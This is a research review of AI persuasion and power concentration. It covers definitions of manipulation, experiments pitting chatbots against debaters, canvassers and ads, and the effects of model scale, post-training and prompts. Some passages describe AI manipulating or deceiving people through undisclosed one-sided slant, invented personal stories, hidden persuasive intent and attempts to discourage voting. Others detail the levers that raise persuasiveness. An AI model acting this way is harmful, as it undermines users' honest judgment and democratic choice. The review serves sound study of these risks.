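# AI persuasion and the concentration of power: the arguments, the evidence and the objections

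## The two concerns and the arguments behind them

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, prefer or do by communicating with them. Power is concentrated when a few people make the important decisions and others cannot check or remove them. Researchers who study the risks of AI worry about both. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, and a system that was better at arguing than any human could move public opinion on a larger scale than any campaign has. The most capable AI also depends on expensive chips, data centers and models, and whoever controls these might gain economic and then political power.

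The systems in question are mostly large language models, which are programs with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers tune these parameters by having the model predict the next fragment of text across trillions of fragments. Further training, known as post-training, shapes how the model behaves in conversation. Compute means the chips and data-center capacity used for training. Researchers measure training in arithmetic operations, and a common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of parameters times the number of text fragments. For a small model called Qwen1.5-0.5B, that is 6 × 0.5 billion × 2.4 trillion, or 7.2 × 10²¹ operations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested that model as a persuader alongside Grok-3, which was then a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable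 in existence. Grok-3's training took an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, about 64,000 times as many.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, prefers or does through communication, without force, whether or not the change is intended. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, leave intent out of their definition because a chatbot can change someone's mind without its designers meaning it to. They give the example of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, though Google had not intended this.

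Persuasion in this wide sense includes both fair and unfair argument, which *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decisions. Deception is the kind of manipulation that gives people false beliefs, as when a chatbot falsely tells a user that their secrets have been published. Coercion is not persuasion, because it works through threats, such as a threat to publish those secrets, or through incentives that nobody could be expected to resist.

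Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three families, which define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as tricking people into faulty beliefs, emotions or reasons, or as pressure that stops short of coercion. Ordinary examples cause problems for all three. Guilt trips and nagging are open, so a definition that requires hidden influence misses them. Graphic warnings about smoking work through feeling more than argument, yet they do not seem manipulative.

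For AI systems, manipulation can usefully be defined as influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment, rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect. Nagging fits this definition badly because it wears down people's judgment openly, and a machine can nag indefinitely. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that manipulation and reasoned persuasion can also be hard to separate in practice, giving the example of a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence and shames the client's body in the same session.

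Consider a chatbot that argues for a rent freeze and cites only true facts, all of them on one side. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, sets out five conditions under which such conduct becomes manipulation:

1. The persuader aims to convince a listener of some thesis.
2. The persuader sincerely holds the thesis to be true and justified.
3. The persuader knows of a true fact that the listener might take as important evidence against it.
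4. The persuader deliberately leaves that fact out, for fear that it would mislead the listener.
5. The listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

Whether the rent-freeze chatbot is persuading or manipulating people depends on the fifth condition. People know that lawyers and salespeople give one side, and can look elsewhere for the other. So a chatbot that a campaign openly presents as its own is persuading, but a general-purpose assistant that gives only one side to users who consult it as an honest adviser is manipulating them, even if everything it says is true. Breakey excuses persuaders who have time only for their strongest points, but that excuse doesn't apply to long or repeated conversations, which chatbots offer.

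The second condition is harder to apply to a language model, since it is unclear whether a model believes anything. It makes sense to look instead at whoever instructed it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), researchers told a model to get people to sign real petitions without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. Participants had little reason to expect an advocate. Presenting one-sided facts in that setting comes close to manipulation, even if the facts are true.

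A chatbot that invents a personal story is an easier case. If it tells a voter that its mother died waiting for an operation, and the voter takes it for a person, it has deceived the voter, even if the hospital statistics it then cites are correct. If the voter knows that the chatbot is software, the story works more like a parable. It can still mislead a voter who assumes that it is based on a real patient.

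The hardest case is an assistant that says only accurate things but whose owner has slanted what it brings up. Users can inspect each reason it gives them but not the selection, which someone decided once, in advance, for everybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an influential account that defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people are unaware of and could not easily become aware of. A deliberate slant fits that definition if it is undisclosed, but not if the owner announces it, as a party newspaper does. If the slant came from the training data and nobody chose it, there is no manipulator to blame, but it may still change people's opinions.

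Detecting such a slant requires a standard of balance, because every answer to a contested question includes some points and omits others. *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes using deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens study balanced material, discuss it and then report their views. The benchmark compares how opinions change after a chat with a model with how they changed in the polls. It can cover only questions that such polls have already addressed, and it assumes that the polls moved people in a good direction. Covert slant may also be less dangerous than it sounds. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), two months of hidden persuasion moved people about a tenth as far as one openly persuasive conversation.

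The larger worry is that a company that could swing elections would hold a power that no voter had granted it, even if it used only honest arguments.

### How an experiment measures persuasion

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from randomized experiments, which share a basic design. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants first rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy stances on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then assigned each person at random. Some held a text conversation with a persuader, either an AI or a human, for a median of six exchanges and 14 minutes. Others, the control group, chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. Afterwards the participants rated the stance again. The persuasive effect is the difference between two averages:

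effect = mean final rating of the persuaded group − mean final rating of the control group

If the persuaded group ends at 58 and the control group at 50, the effect is 8 percentage points.

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average before the conversation starts. Anything else that shifts opinion during the study, such as a news story, should then affect both groups equally and cancel out in the subtraction. The control group has a neutral chat because talking to a chatbot might change people whatever the topic. In *DeliberationBench*, control participants discussed travel, and this precaution mattered because six of the study's twelve topics concerned relations between chatbots and humans.

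An effect of 8 points can come from many people each moving a little, so it does not mean that 8 people in 100 changed sides. The choice of scale can also make the same result look large or small. In the stealth experiment, the single open conversation shifted opinion by 0.49 of a point on a five-point scale, or 0.36 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread). When the researchers sorted the answers into votes for and against, the shift was 21 percentage points. Behavior is a plainer measure. The petition experiment compared the share of people who signed after a persuasive chat with the share who signed after a neutral one.

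Participants in these studies have agreed to read what the persuader writes. That makes the comparison clean, but it also removes the first obstacle any real campaign faces, which is getting people to read its messages.

### Who raised the concerns

Burtell and Woodside wrote their analysis in 2023, when GPT-4 was new. They expected AI to change who holds persuasive power. Money, personal data and access to AI experts would matter more, and rules that bound only companies could shift the advantage to states or criminals. They thought a machine might out-argue a person because it can draft many replies and send the one most likely to work, never tires, and has no reputation to protect. But they also noted that a machine has no body or firsthand experience, and that people may distrust a system controlled by a corporation or government. The gravest possibility they raised was that machines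 would hold most persuasive power, making people's beliefs depend on the very small group that runs the machines. They had no measurements to support these conjectures.

The idea reached a much wider public on October 25, 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, posted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He gave no argument and added only that the results might be very strange (post reproduced in Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*).

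Two years later, Altman described a different version of the worry in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). He said that if the whole world talks to one model, and the model keeps learning from those conversations, it might subtly convince everyone of something without anyone intending it. The host, the economist Tyler Cowen, answered that in his experience as a professor, people are "pretty hard to persuade". Both remarks are weak evidence, because Altman was making a forecast about his own company's technology, and teaching students differs from talking to users who return to an assistant every day.

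Persuasion researchers soon connected their subject with power. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked in 2025 whether larger models persuade better, because if they were much more persuasive, whoever controls the largest ones would benefit. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, placed disinformation and the concentration of wealth and power among several harms that could worsen one another until together they amount to a catastrophe. Bales argued only that this was plausible enough to investigate, and assumed a world in which no single actor dominates.

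*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of expert opinion. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and asked them about 24 AI risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. One risk was "power centralization", which covered AI-driven concentration of power and resources and the resulting unequal sharing of benefits.

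The experts gave power centralization a mean severity of 3.47 out of 5 if organizations and governments carried on as usual. That ranked fourth, just behind three risks at 3.49. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 18.0 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 12.1 to 24.8. Assuming pragmatic and cost-effective countermeasures, they still put it at 11 percent. When the whole panel chose its top three concerns, 23.5 percent of the experts included power centralization, which placed it second, after weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 percent and ahead of disinformation and influence at 22.1 percent.

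These figures show how worried specialists are, but they are a poor guide to how likely the outcome is. Experts rated severity only in areas they claimed to know, and just 80 of the 272 claimed to know power centralization. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be more alarmed than their colleagues. More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, and "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" all qualified as catastrophes, so two experts could give the same number while picturing quite different events. The survey had no separate entry for persuasion. It split the topic between disinformation and a broad item on dangerous capabilities that also included weapons development and cyber-offense.

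### The two arguments as premises

The persuasion argument concludes that a few actors could use AI to shift public opinion at scale. It rests on four premises:

- (A1) AI changes minds better than existing persuaders do.
- (A2) It does so outside experiments, and it reaches many people.
- (A3) The effects last, and rivals do not cancel them.
- (A4) A few actors direct it.

A1 is stronger than the argument needs. A chatbot no better than a good canvasser, but costing almost nothing per conversation, could still matter a great deal. A2 matters more, and it faces the sharpest current objection. Tadepalli argues that the large effects found in studies have not shown up in real politics, because study participants volunteer the attention that campaigns have to fight for. A3 can fail in two ways: people may return to their old views within weeks, or two well-equipped sides may offset each other.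 A4 makes this an argument about power. Altman's later scenario, in which one model nudges everyone and nobody directs it, could satisfy the first three premises but fail the fourth, though it would be alarming for other reasons.

The concentration argument concludes that a few people could come to make the decisions that matter, beyond anyone's power to check or remove them. Its premises are these:

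- (B1) Few actors hold the inputs to frontier AI.
- (B2) Competition does not erode their lead.
- (B3) AI weakens the bargaining power that people get from their work.
- (B4) Economic control becomes political control.
- (B5) Existing checks fail.

B1 can be true and B2 false, as in an industry with only a few leaders that newcomers keep replacing. One Delphi panelist expected AI incumbents to keep their places, using exclusive supply deals and control of computing capacity to hold back new laboratories while antitrust law moved slowly. B3 concerns people's ability to refuse to work, which checks employers and governments because they need labor, though constitutions rarely mention it. Saeri and colleagues cite an analysis arguing that today's spread of power depends on economies, states and cultures needing human labor, thought and consent; as AI replaces these, strikes, consumer choice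 and even votes may lose some of their force. B4 is the least automatic step, because wealth gives its owners political control only if officials, voters or institutions allow it.

Each argument depends on several premises all being true, which can be unlikely even if each premise is likely. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true and the premises were independent, the chance that all five B premises were true would be about 33 percent, and the chance for the four A premises would be about 41 percent. The premises are surely not independent, though. A firm whose competitors cannot erode its lead is also better placed to weaken the checks on it, so B5 is more likely if B2 is true, which raises the joint probability. The premises can also be partly true. A persuasive effect that persists at half its strength, or a regulator that wins some of its cases, weakens the conclusion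 without refuting it.

Some of the arguments support each other. If only a few companies can build frontier models, and those models are the most persuasive, then B1 and B2 provide much of the basis for A4. Skilled persuasion could also help make B5 true, because courts, legislatures and elections restrain the powerful only while enough people want them to.

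## How persuasive AI is compared with people and political advertisements

Premise A1 is that AI changes minds better than existing persuaders do. Early tests did not support it. In April 2024 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compared the persuasiveness of arguments written by three generations of Claude with that of arguments written by people. Each generation scored higher than the one before, and arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then its most capable model, did not differ statistically from the human ones. Axios' *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans* (2024) reported that the researchers already feared such skill could spread disinformation and push people to act against their own interests. But the test was easy. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude 3 AI is almost as good as a human*, nearly 4,000 people judged arguments on 28 topics, and Anthropic had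 kept to less polarizing subjects, such as whether companies should disclose their effect on the climate.

Tests in which AI and people argued back and forth gave similar results at first. *This House Debates AI* pitted Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), against 20 experienced debaters in 100 formal debates. Independent raters gave the model 51.2 percent of the wins, and the paper ranks it sixth among the 21 contestants. But raters can decide that a debater won without changing their own opinions. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) measured participants' opinions before and after short debates against a person or the model. When GPT-4 had its opponent's age, sex and similar details, it was more persuasive than the human debater in 64.4 percent of the comparisons that were not ties.

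*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the seven studies available by May 2025 that compared models with people directly and reported enough statistics to use. The studies had 17,422 participants in total. The pooled effect, measured as Hedges' g, was 0.02 in AI's favor, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, the pooled effect is half a point, and even the top of the interval is only a little over two points.

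The results behind that average varied widely. About 76 percent of the variation between them was more than chance would produce, so AI did better than people in some settings and worse in others. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the differences by model, subject and format. Together, these factors seemed to account for most of the variation, with conversations working better than single messages. But they warn that fitting that many factors to 12 results can produce an explanation that fits only by chance.

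The pooled studies were also old by the standards of the field. Five of the 12 results came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven results came from single messages that readers could not answer. But one of the later studies, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than ordinary people who stood to earn money by persuading quiz-takers. By mid-2025, the evidence showed that AI and people were about equally persuasive on average, but not how a newer model would do in a real conversation against a skilled persuader.

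### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, filing their plans before they collected data. The experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants did not learn whether their partner was a person or a machine. The first three experiments used the ten UK policy stances and the neutral control chat described earlier, and the researchers kept strengthening the human side.

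| Human persuaders | Who they were | AI's lead, in points on a 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | People recruited through Prolific, an online survey platform | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners (87) | Laypeople who came through a four-round online persuasion contest | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters (56) | World-championship debaters | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters (43) | Debaters who had trained with a tool built around the AI that beat them | 4.1 |
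| Professional canvassers (19) | Staff of a UK fundraising firm | 5.9 |

In the first two experiments, AI moved people by about 13.9 points relative to the control group. In the third, the canvassers moved them by 6.9 points, and AI's effect there was nearly twice as large. AI's lead over the elite debaters was 4.6 points, or 6.0 when the comparison uses only the debaters' own experiment, so "about five points" is a safer estimate than an exact figure.

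The human persuaders were motivated and well prepared. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, held about five practice conversations each and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, had a week to prepare and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Persuaders within each group differed little in skill, with an estimated spread of under one point, and no individual was more persuasive than AI.

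In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at important moments. The debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. If they had been losing because they did not know which arguments worked, seeing the AI's answers should have helped more.

### Speed, length and the number of claims

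The debaters could not match the length or speed of the AI's messages, which averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while theirs averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. So Hackenburg and colleagues also ran a version of the AI that had to write at human speed and length.

Delaying the replies was simple, but the models would not reliably stick to a word limit. The researchers therefore reset the requested length each day:

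target for the day = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of conversations already collected. Suppose the debaters average 51 words and the model has averaged 61 over the first half of the study. The target for the second half is then (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5, or 41 words, which brings the overall average back to 51. The constrained AI averaged 55 words and 92 seconds per message.

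When the researchers constrained the AI's speed and length, it was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unconstrained AI and only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Because they changed speed and length together, they cannot say which mattered more.

They think the cause is claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. The unconstrained AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the constrained one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. After controlling for the number of claims, the difference between AI and people was about a point and not statistically distinguishable from zero. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so length alone probably doesn't explain the effect.

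Participants' ratings fit this account. When the AI was constrained, their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how understood they felt fell by only 7 points, and the AI seemed more human to them. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

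Still, nobody randomly assigned people to hear a particular number of claims while holding everything else fixed. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why more claims might persuade more, but they cannot distinguish between them with their data. Each claim may add a little. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a given person cares about. Or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing its contents. The third explanation is the most troubling, and it has some support, because the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt lied to.

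The design of the chat window probably also widened the gap. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep human persuaders from using AI-written text, and people could not start typing until their partner had replied. The experiments therefore compare AI with skilled people who compose every message on the spot, as debaters do. Workers in phone banks and texting campaigns don't always have to do this, and those with a file of prepared answers would be faster.

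### Donations to charity

The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also persuade people to donate money. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each of the 2,888 participants talked with either a canvasser, Claude Opus 4.6 or a neutral chatbot, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers instructed Claude to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

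The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, and AI raised them by 21.3 pence. Compared with the canvassers, AI increased the share of people who gave anything by 6 percentage points and the average gift among those who gave by nearly 13 pence.

Participants in the experiment were giving away money they had received minutes earlier, and refusing the charity would have gained them at most £1. AppcoUK's past donors gave about £36 each on average, from their own pockets. Hackenburg and colleagues call the donation consequential but low-stakes, and acknowledge that AI's effect may differ for large or recurring gifts, or for a vote. The experiment shows that AI can change more than survey answers, but it is much weaker evidence on whether AI could get someone to make a sacrifice. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months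 later, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

### Five to ten months later

The effects on attitudes also faded, though not completely. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants from the first three experiments to rate the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 did. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. AI's lead had shrunk from more than five points to 1.5.

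About a seventh of AI's effect lasted, a small but measurable amount. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, which gave them more freedom in how to analyze it. However, they used the same statistical models as before, and people who had talked to AI were as likely to return for the follow-up as people who had talked to humans.

A common suspicion about survey experiments is that participants tell researchers what they seem to want to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that politeness or inattention could hardly produce an effect that was still present at a follow-up months later. This argument is convincing for the 1.9 points that remained. The 11 points that disappeared could have been sincere changes of mind that wore off, or partly answers that people never meant, and the follow-up does not show which.

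### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

Most political persuasion reaches voters as advertising, so Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with political advertisements. They tested seven models on 19,145 Americans in two experiments, using two issues: whether to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, and whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower in-state tuition at state colleges.

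In the first experiment, run in August 2025, some participants watched a video of 30 to 60 seconds in which a person argued for the tuition policy. Others discussed the policy with a chatbot that argued the same side. Compared with a control group, the chatbots raised the share of people supporting the policy by 20.3 percentage points and the video raised it by 13.5.

The minimum-wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault made the advertisement against the increase appear as a blank page. Chen and colleagues instead used a figure from their own earlier experiment, in which such an advertisement had shifted opinion by 9.7 points. They then reweighted the earlier participants to resemble the new ones, which lowered the figure to 5.9. The chatbots shifted opinion by 13.6 points, which is more than either figure, but the reweighting nearly doubles their lead, from 3.9 points to 7.7.

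Even in the tuition result, the chatbot had more time to persuade than the advertisement did. The advertisement lasted a minute at most. The typical conversation ran to seven turns, in which the chatbot wrote 614 words and the participant 68, and that takes several minutes to read and type. Someone who spends several minutes on an issue may change their mind more than someone who watches a short clip, whether the argument comes from a chatbot or a person. The control group also had no neutral chat, so any general effect of talking to a chatbot counts in the chatbot's favor. The result therefore does not show that a chatbot argues better than the people who wrote the advertisement, though a campaign deciding how to spend its money might care only about which product persuades more people.

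Comparison with the same team's earlier experiments suggests progress, because those used older Claude models and found no significant difference between chatbots and advertisements in a similar setting.

The second experiment, in November 2025, dropped the advertisements and used newer models. Each chatbot argued against its partner's existing view. Chen and colleagues simply told half the chatbots to persuade. They gave the other half an "information prompt", an instruction to rely on facts and evidence that had worked best in the 2025 study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues.

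| Model | Overall effect, in percentage points | With the plain prompt | With the information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Claude was the most persuasive model in both experiments, and Grok was generally the least. On the minimum wage, where the estimates are most precise, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 16.7 percent of people and Grok 4 moved 10.7 percent. Hackenburg and colleagues also found a Claude model the most persuasive in their experiments. But the ranking depends on the instructions. GPT-5 did best with the plain prompt, and the information prompt cut its effect nearly in half. GPT-4.1 had shown a smaller drop in the first experiment.

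Results from Chen and colleagues complicate the claim-density account, which holds that chatbots persuade more when they make more factual claims. They had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies and found no significant relation between how heavily a chatbot used sources, evidence and numbers and how far people's views moved. Urging people to take action, such as calling a state representative, was most strongly related to changes in their views. Chen and colleagues warn against reading that association as causal, and the causation could easily run the other way, since a chatbot may suggest a phone call only once the person has started to agree. Rating how prominent evidence is on a scale from 1 to 5 also differs from counting claims. Even so, it is clearly not true for every model and every prompt that more facts persuade more.

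The chatbots were about twice as effective when they argued for these policies as when they argued against them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, moved 26.2 percent of opponents toward support but only 11.8 percent of supporters toward opposition. Both policies are associated with Democrats, so the gap might mean that AI is more persuasive when it argues for liberal positions, but it could equally come from the two issues chosen or from the conservatives who happen to take surveys on Prolific. The researchers could not tell which explanation is right because they could not randomly assign people's starting opinions.

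### Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland

Voters were less open to persuasion about Kamala Harris and Donald Trump in the fall of 2024 than about policy questions like these, because most Americans had long since decided what they thought of Trump. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. They randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates, and participants rated their preference between the two from 0 to 100.

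| Election | Participants | Gap in candidate preference, in points | Gap in stated votes, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Harris, Trump) | 2,306 | 2.9 | 3.1 for Harris, 2.2 for Trump |
| Canada (Carney, Poilievre) | 1,530 | 10.0 | 8.4 for Carney, 9.8 for Poilievre |
| Poland (Trzaskowski, Nawrocki) | 2,118 | 9.9 | 9.5 for Trzaskowski, 6.3 for Nawrocki |

Each of these figures is the gap in preference between people who heard a case for one candidate and people who heard a case for the other. If both chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved its listeners by only half that gap, or about 1.5 points in the United States and 5 in Canada and Poland. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion relative to a neutral conversation, so their 13.9 points should be compared with the halved figures.

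According to *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, a Science News report on the study, the chatbots moved people toward the candidate they liked less and made their own candidate's supporters more eager to vote. Harris and Trump supporters who talked to a chatbot on their own side rated their likelihood of voting about 2 points higher than those who talked to one on the other side. Instructing the chatbots to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting had no detectable effect.

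When Lin and colleagues told the chatbots not to use facts, the gap in preference fell by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland. One of the journal's reviewers thought this instruction might have impaired the models generally, because it also forbade them to use reason or critical thinking. That criticism is fair, so the drop probably overstates how much facts alone contribute.

A fourth experiment asked 501 people in Massachusetts about a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Among those without extreme views, the gap between people urged to vote yes and people urged to vote no was 22.7 points, about eight times the gap in the Harris–Trump contest. This group had only 193 people, so the exact figure is uncertain.

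Critics say that experiments on AI persuasion overstate its effect by choosing issues on which people have no firm opinions, and this range of results supports them. A large effect on an obscure ballot measure does not imply a similar effect in a presidential race. The objection is weaker for the comparison with human persuaders, because they and the AI argued about the same policies, and an easy audience would have helped both. Many real decisions are also closer to the psychedelics measure than to a presidential race, because voters have often thought very little about local contests, ballot questions and technical regulations.

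### What a shift on a scale says about a vote

Suppose a voter rates two candidates on a scale from 0, complete support for the first, to 100, complete support for the second. A large shift from 20 to 30 still leaves the voter choosing the first candidate, while a small shift from 49 to 52 changes the vote.

The number of votes changed by an average shift depends on where people start. If 1,000 voters are spread evenly along a 100-point scale and everyone moves 3 points in the same direction, about 30 of them cross the middle. If instead 900 of them start within ten points of either end and the other 100 are spread evenly in between, the same shift carries only about four people across. In a polarized country, an average shift can consist almost entirely of committed voters becoming slightly less committed.

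A reviewer of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025) asked how much it meant if someone moved from 100 to 98 on the study's scale. In the review file that *Nature* published with the article, the researchers replied that some participants had also changed their stated vote. After the conversation, the share who said they would vote for Harris if the election were held that day had risen by 2.1 percentage points among people who heard the case for her, and the share who said they would vote for Trump had risen by 1.4 points among people who heard the case for him. These shifts were about as large as the shift on the scale.

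The experiments measured stated voting intentions rather than actual votes. The researchers told participants the study's purpose before election day to avoid affecting the result, so they could not ethically have measured how a lasting, uncorrected effect would change votes. About a third of the effect in the United States remained after 41 days. All of these percentages apply only to people who had the conversation with the AI. If only one voter in ten had it, a 2-point shift among them would move the overall figure by 0.2 points.

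Chen and colleagues count how many people end up on a given side of a five-point scale, which gives larger numbers, as it did in the stealth experiment. A move from "neither agree nor disagree" to "somewhat agree" counts in full, but someone who now somewhat agrees with a higher minimum wage may never vote on that basis. Numbers from the different experiments should not go into a single ranking, because 20 percentage points on tuition and 14 points on a UK policy measure different things.

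### Paid volunteers and untested rivals

Nearly everyone in these studies signed up to take surveys for money. One of *Nature*'s reviewers argued that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments, which would inflate the results. The researchers largely concede this in the same file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. They write that it will be a major challenge to get voters to engage with a chatbot, especially the opposing side's supporters, who moved the most. They also say the chatbots' effects were not much larger than those of ordinary advertisements, particularly in the American race. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which might have put them on guard.

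Hackenburg and colleagues have a partial answer. AI already led in participants' first session, so its lead did not depend on people having grown used to the task, and it held in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined. The debaters and canvassers talked to the same kind of people, so a willing audience should have helped them too.

This supports AI's lead better than it supports the absolute size of the effects, and even the lead may be less secure than it looks. AI gained it by writing almost 300 words at a time, which a paid participant will probably read. A busy voter may stop after two lines and miss most of the claims that made the AI more persuasive. The constrained AI, which was about as good as a well-coached debater, gives a rough idea of how persuasive AI would be in that case.

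Experiments have not yet tested AI against some of the strongest human persuaders. The 2026 experiments left out experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians, and used only text. Meeting in person may help people more than it helps machines, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which video added little to the effect of political messages. The 2026 experiments also matched strangers with strangers. Much real persuasion happens between friends, or between a doctor and a patient, and the experiments did not compare AI with people the listener already trusted.

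## What makes an AI system more persuasive, and what it costs in accuracy

The AI models that were more persuasive than debaters and canvassers were large and proprietary, and their makers keep most of the training methods private. If the models' persuasiveness comes mainly from size, only the few companies that can pay for the largest training runs will have it. If it comes from techniques that work on any model, a fringe party, a scammer or a foreign intelligence service could have it too.

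Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried to separate these causes in a study published in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, they collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people in the UK, some of whom took part more than once. They used 19 models to argue for stances on 707 political issues, in conversations that averaged seven turns and nine minutes. They then used another AI system to check 466,769 factual claims from those conversations.

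### Separating size, training and instructions

The newest model is often also the largest and the most heavily trained, so comparing products reveals little about why one persuades better. To measure the effect of each factor separately, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues randomly assigned which model each participant talked to, which of eight prompts (written instructions) the model followed, and whether it received personal information about the participant.

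Size was harder to isolate, because nobody can randomly assign a size to an existing model. The researchers took open-weight models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters and gave them all the same post-training, on 100,000 ordinary conversations. They then fitted a line:

persuasive effect = a + b × log₁₀(training compute)

Across all the models, the gain in persuasion from ten times as much compute was 1.59 points on the 100-point scale, with a 95 percent interval from 1.07 to 2.13. The gain was 1.83 points among models with identical post-training, but only 0.32 among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Compute was therefore a poor guide to which commercial model would persuade best.

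Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, but the March 2025 version moved people 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.59 points, so a gain of 3.5 points from size alone would take about 160 times as much compute (10^(3.5/1.59)).

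| Change | Gain, in points | Effect before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 | about 8.6 |
| Reward model added to open-weight Llama models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Reward model added to proprietary models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of a plain prompt | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 | 8.5 |

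The study found gains in persuasiveness of up to 51 percent from post-training and 27 percent from prompting. The 27 percent gain came from a prompt to provide facts and evidence, measured against a plain prompt that told models only to be as persuasive as they could. Political scientists have promoted moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views, but both did worse than the plain prompt. They may still work when people use them, since a listener might doubt that a machine's sympathy is real. The facts prompt also has limits, as Chen and colleagues found that it made GPT-5 less persuasive.

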